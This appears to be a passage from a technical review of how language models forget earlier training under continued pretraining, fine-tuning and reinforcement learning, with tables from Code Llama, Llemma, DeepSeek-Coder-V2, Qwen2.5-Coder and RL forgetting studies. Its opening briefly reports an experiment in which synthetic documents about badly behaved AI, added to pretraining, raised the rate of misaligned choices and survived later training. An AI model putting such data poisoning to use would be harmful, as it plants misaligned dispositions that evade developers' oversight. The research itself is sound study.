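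The good disposition may have lasted because none of the later training opposed it. The fine-tuning included 150,000 safety examples, but they mainly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or the pursuit of power. The supervised fine-tuning was also less than 1% as long as pretraining. The experiment shows that a disposition can survive a typical amount of unrelated later training, but it doesn't show how much training against that disposition would be needed to remove it.

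Another result suggests that the amount could be small, even after a long pretraining run. Tice and colleagues trained the finished ordinary model on just 1 billion more tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. After the usual later training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining. These figures are apparently for tests without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The late stage was about 0.2% as long as all the training before it and used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model trained on them throughout. When the researchers instead added the documents about badly behaved AI late, the harmful effect did survive later training.

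The study also used no reinforcement learning, tested only single decisions between two options and trained each model only once. Its planted documents described how AI systems behave, so the results may not carry over to values that a model absorbs from ordinary writing by and about people.

### Whether any study fits four separate rates

None of these studies fitted separate rates for facts, skills, formats and values on one training run. Chang and colleagues came closest to the method needed, but their constants are for three ways of testing the same facts. Kalajdzievski tested prediction changes, science questions and refusals on the same two runs, but fitted a curve only to the prediction changes. Harmon and colleagues compared models only before and after training, and we can't tell from two measurements whether a loss was quick and has stopped or is slow and still going.

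The scores also have no common unit, so losing a quarter of a log-probability gain, a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of refusals are different amounts of damage. To compare rates fairly, researchers would have to save many copies of a model during one training run, test facts, skills, formats and values on each copy, and express every loss as a share of the model's original performance above chance. They would also have to repeat the run with different later data, since the order of damage in Kalajdzievski's model reversed between training on news articles and training on instructions.

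## Large continued-pretraining runs compared with their original budgets

Most controlled experiments on forgetting use far less later training than pretraining. Developers who turn general models into specialists in code or mathematics have used much more, in one case training on more tokens than the model had seen before. They didn't design these runs to measure forgetting, but the results are some of the only evidence about what happens when the number of later tokens approaches or exceeds the number of original tokens.

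### The runs

The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024 and are long outdated as products. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 on code. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained two of the resulting models further on mathematics. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describe code models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The token count for Qwen2.5-Math comes from *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). Dashes mark missing figures.

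| Model | Original tokens | Later tokens | Quotient | Later mixture | Peak learning rate | General test, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 34B | 2.5 trillion | 50 billion | 0.02 | 95% math and science, 3% code, 2% general text | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | MMLU science: 40.5% → 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 18 trillion | over 1 trillion | 0.06 | Mathematics | — | — |
| Llemma 7B | 2.5 trillion | about 175 billion | 0.07 | As for Llemma 34B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | MMLU science: 25.1% → 37.7% |
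| Code Llama 13B | 2 trillion | 500 billion | 0.25 | 85% code, 8% text about code, 7% general text | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | TruthfulQA: 41.9% → 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 18 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 0.31 | 70% code, 20% general text, 10% math | — | — |
| Code Llama 70B | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.5 | As for Code Llama 13B | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | — |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 4.2 trillion | 6 trillion | 1.43 | 60% code, 30% general text, 10% math | As in DeepSeek-V2 | MMLU: 79.2%, against 78.1% for a general sister model |

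Llemma's original token count includes Llama 2's pretraining and the 500 billion tokens of Code Llama's training. Azerbayev and colleagues report 200 billion tokens of later training for the 7-billion-parameter model, but its training broke down after 42,000 of the planned 48,000 steps, or about 175 billion tokens.

Some recent mid-training stages fall in the same range. The ratio of the mid-training budget to the original pretraining budget is about 0.13 for the largest K2-Horizon model and nearly 0.5 for the model in *Closing the Loop*, although the latter's mid-training was effectively SFT.

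### Code Llama, with little general text

Only 80 billion of the 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's pretraining were code. Rozière and colleagues then trained the models on about 425 billion tokens of code, 40 billion of text about code and 35 billion of general text. They included the general text to help the models keep their language skills. They got their best results by returning to Llama 2's original learning rate, although developers usually lower the rate for later training. In a short final stage, they trained the models at a much lower rate to handle longer inputs.

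As intended, the training improved the 7-billion-weight model's programming, raising the share of HumanEval problems it solved from 12.2% to 33.5%. Two other tests measured changes outside programming. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that a grading model judges both true and informative. The sentiment score measures how positively a model continues sentences about people of different professions, religions and other groups, on a scale from −1 to 1.

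| Weights | TruthfulQA, Llama 2 | TruthfulQA, Code Llama | Sentiment, Llama 2 | Sentiment, Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.3% | 26.2% | 0.304 | 0.230 |
| 13 billion | 41.9% | 33.3% | 0.330 | 0.176 |
| 34 billion | 43.5% | 34.6% | 0.318 | 0.255 |

Each model lost about a fifth of its TruthfulQA score. Some of that loss may come from a change in how the models answer, since an evasive answer fails the test even if the model could have given the right one. The models also became more neutral about people. A knowledge test would miss this change in tone, which isn't damage in the ordinary sense.

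The gap on TruthfulQA remained after instruction tuning. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama Instruct scored 47.4%, while the Llama 2 chat model of the same size scored 67.2%. The two models had different instruction tuning, so code training may not account for the whole difference.

Azerbayev and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama on the science and math subjects of MMLU. Llama 2 scored 29.9% and Code Llama scored 25.1%, about what guessing would give. On 32 math questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, Llama 2 got eight right and Code Llama got three. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with the form of the answers, and they found that Code Llama often failed to finish its reasoning with a valid answer. Llemma, made by training Code Llama further on mathematics, got 17 of the 32 right.

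Despite these losses, later training was far from erasing pretraining. Rozière and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on the Code Llama mixture. After 500 billion tokens, its loss was only where Code Llama's had been about 240 billion tokens earlier, and the gap was still widening. If code training had overwritten everything Llama 2 had learned, the two models should have ended up alike. However, the comparison uses loss on the new mixture, so it only measures retention of the parts of pretraining that help with code and text about code.

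*DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) compares two models of about 6.7 billion weights on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers trained the first from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code, and it scored 36.6%. They made the second by continuing the pretraining of a general model on 2 trillion tokens, of which 70% were source code and only 6% were general text, and it scored 49.1%. The second model's later data also had more text about code and mathematics than the first model's, which probably helped. Still, the 12.5-point difference suggests that much of the general pretraining survived 2 trillion tokens with little general text. The paper doesn't compare the second model with the one it started from, so the result doesn't show how much it lost.

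### DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 30% general text

Zhu and colleagues started from a copy of DeepSeek-V2 saved after 4.2 trillion tokens of training. They trained it on 6 trillion more, including 1.8 trillion tokens of general text from DeepSeek-V2's training data. They did this for models with 16 billion and 236 billion weights, each of which uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token.

They don't report general test scores for the checkpoints they started from. Instead, they compare the finished code models with the chat versions of DeepSeek-V2, whose pretraining continued on the general data. Since both branches share a starting point, the comparison shows how the results of code training differed from those of more general training, much like the distribution shift in Wang and colleagues' law.

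| Test | General, 236B | Code, 236B | General, 16B | Code, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 79.7 | 83.9 | 48.1 | 61.2 |
| MMLU | 78.1 | 79.2 | 55.7 | 60.1 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 86.7 | 82.3 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 53.4 | 47.5 | 35.5 | 30.8 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 61.4 | 60.0 | 42.8 | 28.7 |
| CLUEWSC (Chinese pronouns) | 89.9 | 85.9 | 80.0 | 76.5 |

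The code models reasoned better and did slightly better on MMLU, but they recalled fewer facts. On the two fact tests, the larger code model scored 5% and 11% lower, in relative terms, than its general counterpart. The smaller one scored 9% and 13% lower.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller code model's weakness on facts mainly to having relatively little web data, but the token counts make this a weak explanation. The smaller general model had seen 5.7 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V2's data. The smaller code model had seen 4.2 trillion tokens of the same data and then 1.8 trillion tokens of general text, or 6 trillion in total. The code model had seen at least as much general text but recalled fewer facts, so its code and math training probably displaced some facts or made them harder to reach. Differences in chat training may also have contributed. Zhu and colleagues' explanation remains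 plausible for the larger code model, because its general counterpart had seen 8.1 trillion tokens.

The smaller model's 14-point deficit on AGIEval is harder to explain. It contrasts with the gain on MMLU, which also uses exam questions, so the cause may be the answer format.

Despite these losses, this run is good evidence that a model can keep its broad competence at a quotient well above 1 when nearly a third of the later data is general text. An overwriting ratio of 1.4 or lower therefore can't hold for every data mixture, unless "overwritten" means only a modest loss of factual recall.

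### How much of the later data was new

A quotient of 1.43 overstates how much new material DeepSeek-Coder-V2 learned from. Excluding general text leaves 4.2 trillion tokens of code and math, which gives a quotient of 1. But Zhu and colleagues had collected only about 1.39 trillion distinct tokens of these kinds (1.17 trillion of code and 0.22 trillion of math), a third of the original budget, so the training must have made about three passes over them. DeepSeek-V2's own data probably included some of the same code, which would make the amount of new material smaller still.

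These runs often repeat data. Code Llama was trained for about two passes over its code, and Llemma 7B for about three over a 55-billion-token collection. The law Bethune and colleagues fitted uses the number of distinct tokens, so applying it to the totals in the table would be a mistake.

Some of Qwen2.5-Coder's training data was already in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Hui and colleagues took their general text from that data, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes adding the data for Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math to it. Removing just the general text lowers the quotient from 0.31 to about 0.25. An unknown share of the code and math was also in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, so the quotient for new material could be much lower. The same problem affects Qwen2.5-Math, whose quotient is only 0.06 even before any overlap is removed.

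The quotient also ignores the learning rate. The 13-billion-weight Code Llama model was trained on 500 billion tokens in 125,000 steps, at an average learning rate of about half the peak, so the summed learning rate was about 19. Under the law from Wang and colleagues, with the constants used earlier, the distribution shift would have reached about 90% of its ceiling, and doubling the training would raise it only to about 92%. If the law applied to a model this large, the quotient would hardly matter beyond this point, and the choice of data would matter much more. But Wang and colleagues fitted the law to much smaller models and different text.

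### How developers choose their mixtures

Developers don't pick a mixture at random and then see how much the model forgets. Hui and colleagues tried three mixtures for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder and kept the one with the best average:

| Code / general text / math | Basic coding | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 49.8 | 23.8 | 42.8 | 58.3 |
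| 85% / 10% / 5% | 43.3 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 70.0 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 48.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 73.5 |

The model trained on the chosen mixture scored 20 points higher on MMLU than the model trained only on code. After correcting for guessing, that means it answered about half the questions correctly, compared with about a quarter for the code-only model. Hui and colleagues write that the chosen mixture outperformed the others, including those with more code, but the code-only model scored higher on both of their coding measures, though only by about two points.

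After training on code alone, the model scored only four points higher on MMLU than StarCoder2-7B, which was trained from scratch mainly on code and scored 38.8%. If the trials started from Qwen2.5, as the released model did, this training may have removed most of the advantage of general pretraining. Hui and colleagues don't report the length of the trials or the starting model's scores, so readers can't calculate how much the model lost or how quickly.

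This comparison is more useful than most of the published scores because it includes mixtures that the developers rejected. It also suggests that a moderate share of old text helps much more than the constants from Wang and colleagues imply, since under those constants 20% replay would reduce the distribution shift by only about 4%. However, the trials varied the math as well as the general text, and a benchmark score can't be converted directly into loss.

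Developers' efforts to prevent forgetting also distort comparisons between runs. In the main table, runs with larger quotients tend to include more general text, which makes up 2% of the mixture for Llemma, 7% for Code Llama, 20% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 30% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Because this text helps prevent forgetting, a curve of forgetting against quotient for these runs would look too flat. The runs can show that a model with a high quotient can keep its abilities, but not how forgetting would grow if a developer trained for longer on the same mixture.

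Some runs may also have damaged a model so badly that its developers never released it. If so, the published runs make high ratios of later training to original training look safer than they are.

### What developers compare their models with

To measure forgetting, developers would have to test a model immediately before and after later training, with the same prompts. They often make a different comparison that answers a different question:

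- Hui and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Coder's general scores beside those of other code models. The 7-billion-weight version's 68.0% on MMLU looks excellent next to 36.4% for an older DeepSeek model, but the comparison doesn't show whether it scored lower than Qwen2.5.
- Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, report that their recipe for continued pretraining raised a 15-billion-weight model's average accuracy 9% above the result of continuing on the original data. This is a good test of whether new data is worth using, but an average can conceal losses.
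- In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the headline results are all mathematical.

Summaries can also be more favorable than the detailed results. In *CodeGemma* (2024), a Google team calls its model's language understanding "remarkably resilient" after 500 billion to 1 trillion tokens of mostly code. Zhu and colleagues say DeepSeek-Coder-V2's general language performance is comparable to DeepSeek-V2's. Most of their tests support this, but their discussion of the larger model doesn't mention that it scored 4 to 6 points lower on both tests of factual recall.

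Developers rarely publish the loss on old text or count the questions a model stopped answering correctly. The curves in *Code Llama*, for example, show the loss on the new mixture. Outside researchers can measure some of the forgetting themselves when developers release the versions of a model from before and after continued pretraining, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5. Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting in such widely used models than academic experiments on sequential training had led them to expect. Developers' careful mixing of old and new data could explain much of that difference, since many of those experiments use no old data.

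Their item counts also show that Qwen2.5-Math, with about a fifth as much later training as Qwen2.5-Coder from the same model family, lost far more answers in liberal arts.

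## How forgetting grows during reinforcement learning

The specialist code and math models learned from text their developers had collected, whereas in reinforcement learning (RL) a model learns from its own answers. RL usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the same gain on the new task, but long RL runs can still damage both older skills and those learned during the run.

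### How an RL update works

SFT raises the probability of every token in a supplied answer, however unlikely the model was to write that answer. An RL update instead raises or lowers the probability of each answer that the model sampled, according to the answer's advantage, which is its score relative to the other answers to the same question. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the usual formula is

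advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight answers are right. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

RL can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so it mostly moves probability among answers the model already had a reasonable chance of giving. Suppose a model gives one right answer a probability of 0.3, another right answer 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.6. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling the others gives the right answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Of all the distributions that contain only right answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, ln(1/0.4) = 0.92. SFT on examples that always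 use the second right answer would push that answer's probability toward 1, where the KL divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30.

*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, includes a proof that RL with right-or-wrong scores converges to the always-right model closest to the original, among those the network can represent. The proof assumes conditions that real neural networks don't generally meet. It also measures closeness by a divergence averaged over the new model's answers, whereas most measures of forgetting average over the original model's answers.

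### Less forgetting for the same gain

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on math, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs that SFT and RL achieved between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks. RL left the older scores nearly unchanged. SFT lowered them, most sharply in math, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops in the older scores.

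The RL runs had no penalty for drifting from the original model, and their learning rates (1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵) overlapped with those used for SFT (1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵). So unusually small learning rates can't explain RL's advantage here, although they may add to it in a pipeline like Instella-MoE's, where the peak rate in RL was a hundredth of the rate in SFT.

The researchers needed far more runs to find out what predicts forgetting than a language model allows, so they built a toy task. A small network learned to classify pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained further on digits alone. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. Each training method had about 500 runs, counting copies saved partway through. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence from the original network explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and SFT and RL runs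 fell on the same curve. Total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

This law uses the KL divergence on the new task, so a developer can monitor that divergence without data from old tasks. The law also implies that RL limits forgetting only by keeping the model close to the original. In the toy task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels required the least divergence, and a model trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than one trained with RL. Nobody can calculate the ideal answers for a language model this way, so this result comes only from the toy task.

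### Why a model's own answers protect it

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| New task | Gain with SFT | Average loss on other tasks with SFT | Gain with RL | Average loss on other tasks with RL |
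|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They are less convinced that KL divergence explains the difference. In their runs with two smaller models, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. After RL on arithmetic puzzles, for example, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model had a divergence of 34.9 but lost only 0.9 points on other tasks. After SFT on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, the same model had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. Pooling different tasks may exaggerate the mismatch, because divergences this large are probably totals over whole answers, which would be larger for tasks with longer answers.

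Chen and colleagues propose a different explanation, using two bell curves to represent old and new behavior. SFT has to cover all the new examples, so it takes probability away from the old curve. RL moves the new curve toward its target and barely changes the old one. In their simulation, RL forgot less than SFT only when the model started with two separate curves. With one curve, RL forgot slightly more. Even with two, RL began to forget when the target was far away.

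Their experiment with SFT on a model's own answers is more informative than the simulation. They sampled answers from the original model and kept only the correct ones. By the reasoning in *RL's Razor*, these are samples from the always-correct model closest to the original, so they should be nearly ideal training data. But a 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on such answers to MMLU questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for RL, and its divergence was nearly ten times as large. Training for two passes on a fixed set of samples probably taught the model to favor those particular answers. When Chen and colleagues had the Qwen models write new answers before each pass, SFT caused little or no forgetting. The protection against forgetting therefore seems to come from sampling new answers as the model changes.

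Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn the two-curve picture into a theorem. Let β be the share of the model's probability that goes to old behavior. If the old and new behaviors don't overlap, the SFT loss on new data alone includes the term

ln(1/(1 − β))

This is 2.3 when β is 0.9, 0.69 when β is 0.5 and zero when β is zero, so training pushes the old behavior out completely. For RL, they assume a target in which old behavior has a share α. The corresponding term is

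β × ln(β/α) + (1 − β) × ln((1 − β)/(1 − α))

It is smallest when β equals α, so the model keeps the old behavior.

Much of this contrast comes from the assumption that the RL target contains the old behavior while the SFT data doesn't. The same paper proves that SFT also keeps old behavior if developers mix old examples into the data. In practice, old behavior would enter the RL target through a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. But *RL's Razor* used no such penalty, and Chen and colleagues usually found the same trade-off without one. The theorem also leaves out prompts. A language model can often use the prompt to select the appropriate behavior, so learning a new behavior needn't make the old one less likely on every prompt.

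### Losing problems the model had solved

The evidence for RL's advantage comes from fairly short runs. If Chen and colleagues measure batch size in questions, their runs lasted about 190 to 310 steps. Longer or more frequently checked runs show that models often stop solving problems they solved earlier in RL.

In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight copies of each model during training. Their temporal forgetting score is the share of benchmark questions that at least one saved copy answered correctly but the final one got wrong. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. By the paper's definition, these are shares of all questions, although the abstract describes them as shares of the final errors. The 56.1% came from an SFT run, and the highest score after RL was 45.5%.

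Both high scores come from GPQA, a four-option science test, where guessing inflates them. A model that guessed at random on each of eight tries would get 90% of questions right at least once but only 25% right on the last try, for a temporal forgetting score of 65%, higher than any model's in the study. The RL scores on two math tests without answer options, which range from 6.4% to 19.0%, are more credible, though they too include questions the model could solve only sometimes.

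Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, cite that range and look for the same effect in models that use tools over several turns. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, saving a copy every five steps for 500 steps. The final copy solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553 had been solved by at least three copies. Requiring three successes removes only some of the luck, because with 100 copies, a question that each copy has a 5% chance of solving would pass 88% of the time. In separate runs, training the best copy on guidance from earlier ones raised average accuracy on search questions by 2.6 to 7.4 points across three models, which suggests that at least some of the lost ability was real.

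The advantage formula helps explain such losses. Once a model solves a problem on every attempt, that problem no longer affects the update, while updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting mix of gains and losses correct-set turnover. During 200 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-weight model that reads text and images, accuracy leveled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

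They also rechecked problems that the model had solved on every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 rechecks (21%), it now failed at least once. This doesn't establish forgetting, because a model with a constant 97% chance of success on each attempt would fail at least once in 22% of rechecks if each check used eight attempts, their usual number. The benefit of revisiting mastered problems is better evidence that retention matters. Using about 2% of the training prompts for this raised the average on eight benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%, so a small share was enough, as it was with replay of pretraining text.

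*Arctic-SWE* gives the clearest measurement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to fix software bugs, with no KL penalty. To save computation, they retired each task once the model had solved it on all eight attempts. They later tested copies from steps 350 and 500 on a sample of tasks retired by step 350:

| Source of the retired tasks | Average reward at step 350 | Average reward at step 500 |
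|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 |
| SWE-rebench | 0.946 | 0.845 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 |

Lucky successes can't explain this drop of 10 to 12 points, because the researchers also retested the tasks at step 350. Performance on new problems fell too. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, the model rose from 47.4% before RL to a peak of 64.2% at step 250. It then lost 8.6 points over the next 200 steps, about half of what RL had added. The training reward hardly showed the decline, because it counted every retired task as still solved.

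A 9-billion-weight model trained on the same tasks with the same settings lost only 0.3 to 1.3 points on its retired tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep old solutions while learning the remaining hard ones. Their explanation fits Marek and colleagues' evidence on spare capacity, but one pair of runs can't confirm it.

### Losing abilities from before RL

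A model that learns to fix a bug during RL and later forgets how hasn't necessarily lost anything from pretraining. To check, researchers have to compare it with the model as it was before RL. Li and colleagues did this for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was trained with RL on math. It went from right to wrong on 2.4% of the questions on one math test, 6.4% on another and 15.7% on GPQA. Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing attributes 13.6 points of the GPQA loss to chance, leaving about 2%. These losses are small, and two of the three tests cover math, the subject the model was trained on during RL.

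Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets!*, found much larger losses on a broader range of abilities. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads text and images, on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, math, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent tasks unfamiliar to the model, arguing that earlier comparisons had made retention too easy by using old or narrow tasks. The table separates the two kinds of loss. GSPO is a newer method related to GRPO, and CPO is the method the paper proposes.

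| Training method | New tasks, each tested right after its training | New tasks, tested after all five stages | Eleven general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5% |
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Models trained with GRPO lost 11 points on the tasks they had learned and 6 points on the general average. With GSPO, the losses were 14 and 9 points. SFT still did worse on both measures. The general average combines gains on some tests with losses on others. After GRPO, one visual math score rose from 56.9% to 65.1%, while accuracy on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 47.6%.

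The reward penalized answers shorter than 20 words. This length penalty is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, though it could account for part of it because some benchmarks expect short answers. CPO, which finds the weights that moved most in each stage and penalizes further movement in them, raised the general average under the same length penalty. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead barely helped on the new tasks.

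These models had already been trained further between pretraining and RL, so the abilities they lost during RL did not always come from pretraining. The comparison with SFT also depends on the whole training recipe, since Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting from SFT and RL in finished reasoning models, which also differed in their training data.

### How far a model drifts as steps accumulate

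If KL divergence predicts forgetting, the next thing to know is how it grows over a run. For small changes, Luo and colleagues use an approximation much like the curvature formula for loss:

KL ≈ ½ × sensitivity × distance²

where distance is how far the weights have moved and sensitivity is how strongly the model's predictions respond to movement in that direction. As before, distance grows in proportion to the number of steps if the updates all push the same way, and with its square root if their directions are random. Because KL divergence grows with the square of distance, ten times as many steps could mean anything from 10 to 100 times the divergence while the approximation holds.

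On a fixed set of questions, this growth should eventually stop. In the idealized case from *RL's Razor*, the closest model that always answers correctly has a divergence of ln(1/success rate) from the original. If the original model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, this divergence is 1.39 for the whole answer. Real runs can go further because training on other questions keeps changing the weights.

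Luo and colleagues measured divergence on earlier tasks after each training stage. Divergence was much larger with GSPO than with CPO, and the gap widened in later stages. The stages used different tasks and amounts of data, so we can't calculate a growth rate per step from these measurements.

They also disagree with *RL's Razor* about where to measure. They argue that divergence on the new task indicates forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar, and prove a limit based on divergence on the old task:

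loss of reward ≤ reward range × √(answer length/2 × KL per token)

The limit is too loose to be much use in practice. With 1,000-token answers and rewards from 0 to 1, guaranteeing that average reward falls by less than 0.1 would require a mean KL divergence below 0.00002 per token.

### Whether developers still penalize drift

A developer can discourage drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

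objective = reward − coefficient × KL divergence from a reference model

The original GRPO included such a penalty, but practice now varies. DAPO and GSPO, two newer methods, drop it to help models learn more, and *Arctic-SWE* trained without it. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model that writes code for graphics chips, reports that the reward stopped rising even when the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001. The developers limited the size of the gradients instead.

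A stronger penalty can preserve more of a model's existing abilities but also limit what it learns. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) studied models that write formal proofs. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 kept a model from losing its ability to solve problems within many attempts, but the model performed little better than it had before RL.

Even with a penalty, the model may not stay close to its pretrained version. The reference model that the penalty compares it with is often the model after SFT. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long runs that periodically replace the reference, which limits drift within each period but not over the whole run. In some experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the reference is the recent copy of the model that generated the current batch of answers. This penalty prevents training from collapsing when rewards are rare, but doesn't keep the model close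 to its starting point.

The penalty also usually covers only prompts from the current task. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, it raised GRPO's final accuracy on the five tasks from 48.5% to 52.2% in the 4-billion-weight model, but did not help consistently across three model sizes. *CoScale-RL* (2026) takes the more drastic approach of restarting from the initial model for the last round, after several rounds that gather data and identify solvable problems.

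### Laws for reward but none for forgetting

Researchers have fitted equations to what RL teaches. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests two, including this S-shaped curve from Khatri and colleagues:

performance = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting performance, A is the performance ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B is the steepness. The other equation is a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both equations predicted math performance well at up to twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable for coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits similar laws in a computer game and argues that no single law of this kind holds for every RL environment, partly because the training data changes as the model does.

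No published law appears to relate forgetting to RL steps or compute. *RL's Razor* plots forgetting against KL divergence, so predicting the effect of a longer run from its curve would also require a curve of divergence against steps. *Arctic-SWE* measured its retired tasks at only two points. Bian and colleagues saved 100 copies of their model, which would be enough to draw a curve, but researchers would have to test the copies on abilities the model had before RL and sample each question many times to separate forgetting from chance.

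## Whether any study identifies an overwriting ratio

No published study appears to identify an overwriting ratio, which would be a fixed ratio of later to earlier training at which a model has lost a specified share of its prior behavior. If the ratio were 0.1, a model pretrained on 1 trillion tokens would lose that share after 100 billion later tokens, and one pretrained on 10 trillion would lose it after 1 trillion. Several results are evidence against a fixed ratio.

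### What would identify a ratio

A convincing study would have to meet four conditions:

- The researchers vary the amounts of pretraining and later training independently.
- Forgetting depends only on the quotient, so doubling both amounts leaves it unchanged.
- The researchers choose the threshold before seeing the results, for example a compute multiplier of 50%.
- The same number holds at other learning rates and with other data mixtures.

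Over a limited range, forgetting might follow

forgetting = c × D_later^a / D_pre^b

where D_later and D_pre are the numbers of later and pretraining tokens. Doubling both multiplies forgetting by 2^(a − b), so a ratio requires b to equal a. If b is zero, the length of pretraining makes no difference, and if b is negative, longer pretraining makes forgetting worse. Researchers who use only one pretrained model, as Kalajdzievski did, can estimate a but not b.

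The value of b also depends on the measure, and is lower for the compute multiplier than for the loss itself.

### A law that can't separate pretraining from size

Bethune and colleagues gave every model about 100 pretraining tokens per weight, so in their law the number of weights, N, stands for both size and pretraining. If r is the ratio of later to earlier tokens, the later dataset has D = r × 100N tokens. Without replay, the law becomes

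loss rise − E = A × (100 × r × N)^β / N^α = A × 100^β × r^β × N^(β − α)

In all 12 domains, α is larger than β, so at a fixed ratio larger models forget less. With ten times as many weights, the part of the rise that depends on size falls to between 36% (arXiv papers) and 68% (OpenWebText2) of its former value.

Solving the equation for the ratio that causes a chosen amount of damage shows that this ratio grows as N^((α − β)/β). On arXiv papers, raising the loss by 0.1 on top of the fixed rise takes about 760,000 tokens for the 109-million-weight model, or 0.007% of its pretraining. For the 334-million-weight model, it takes about 12 million tokens, or 0.036%. Tripling the model's size therefore raises the supposed ratio fivefold. Both token counts are within the range that Bethune and colleagues tested.

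This rules out one ratio for all model sizes, at least along the line they studied. It doesn't rule out a separate ratio for each size. Since D_pre is about 100N in every run, the same law could be written as

loss rise − E = A × 100^β × (D/D_pre)^β × N^(β − α)

This version, which depends on the quotient and on model size, would fit the data about equally well, as would versions in which pretraining has no effect or does harm. Bethune and colleagues acknowledge that they explored only this line. They chose it because most developers train one model per size, and because pretraining a full grid would have cost too much.

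### Experiments that vary the length of pretraining

Wang and colleagues come closest to varying the amounts of pretraining and later training independently. The distribution shift they measured was about the same no matter when in pretraining they switched to new text, so b is close to zero for that measure. Runs with the same token quotient can have different shifts, because the shift depends on the summed learning rate.

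Measured from the moment of the switch, forgetting does depend partly on a quotient. If the learning rate stays constant throughout, their law gives

loss rise = shift − A × S_pre^(−α) × (1 − (1 + q)^(−α))

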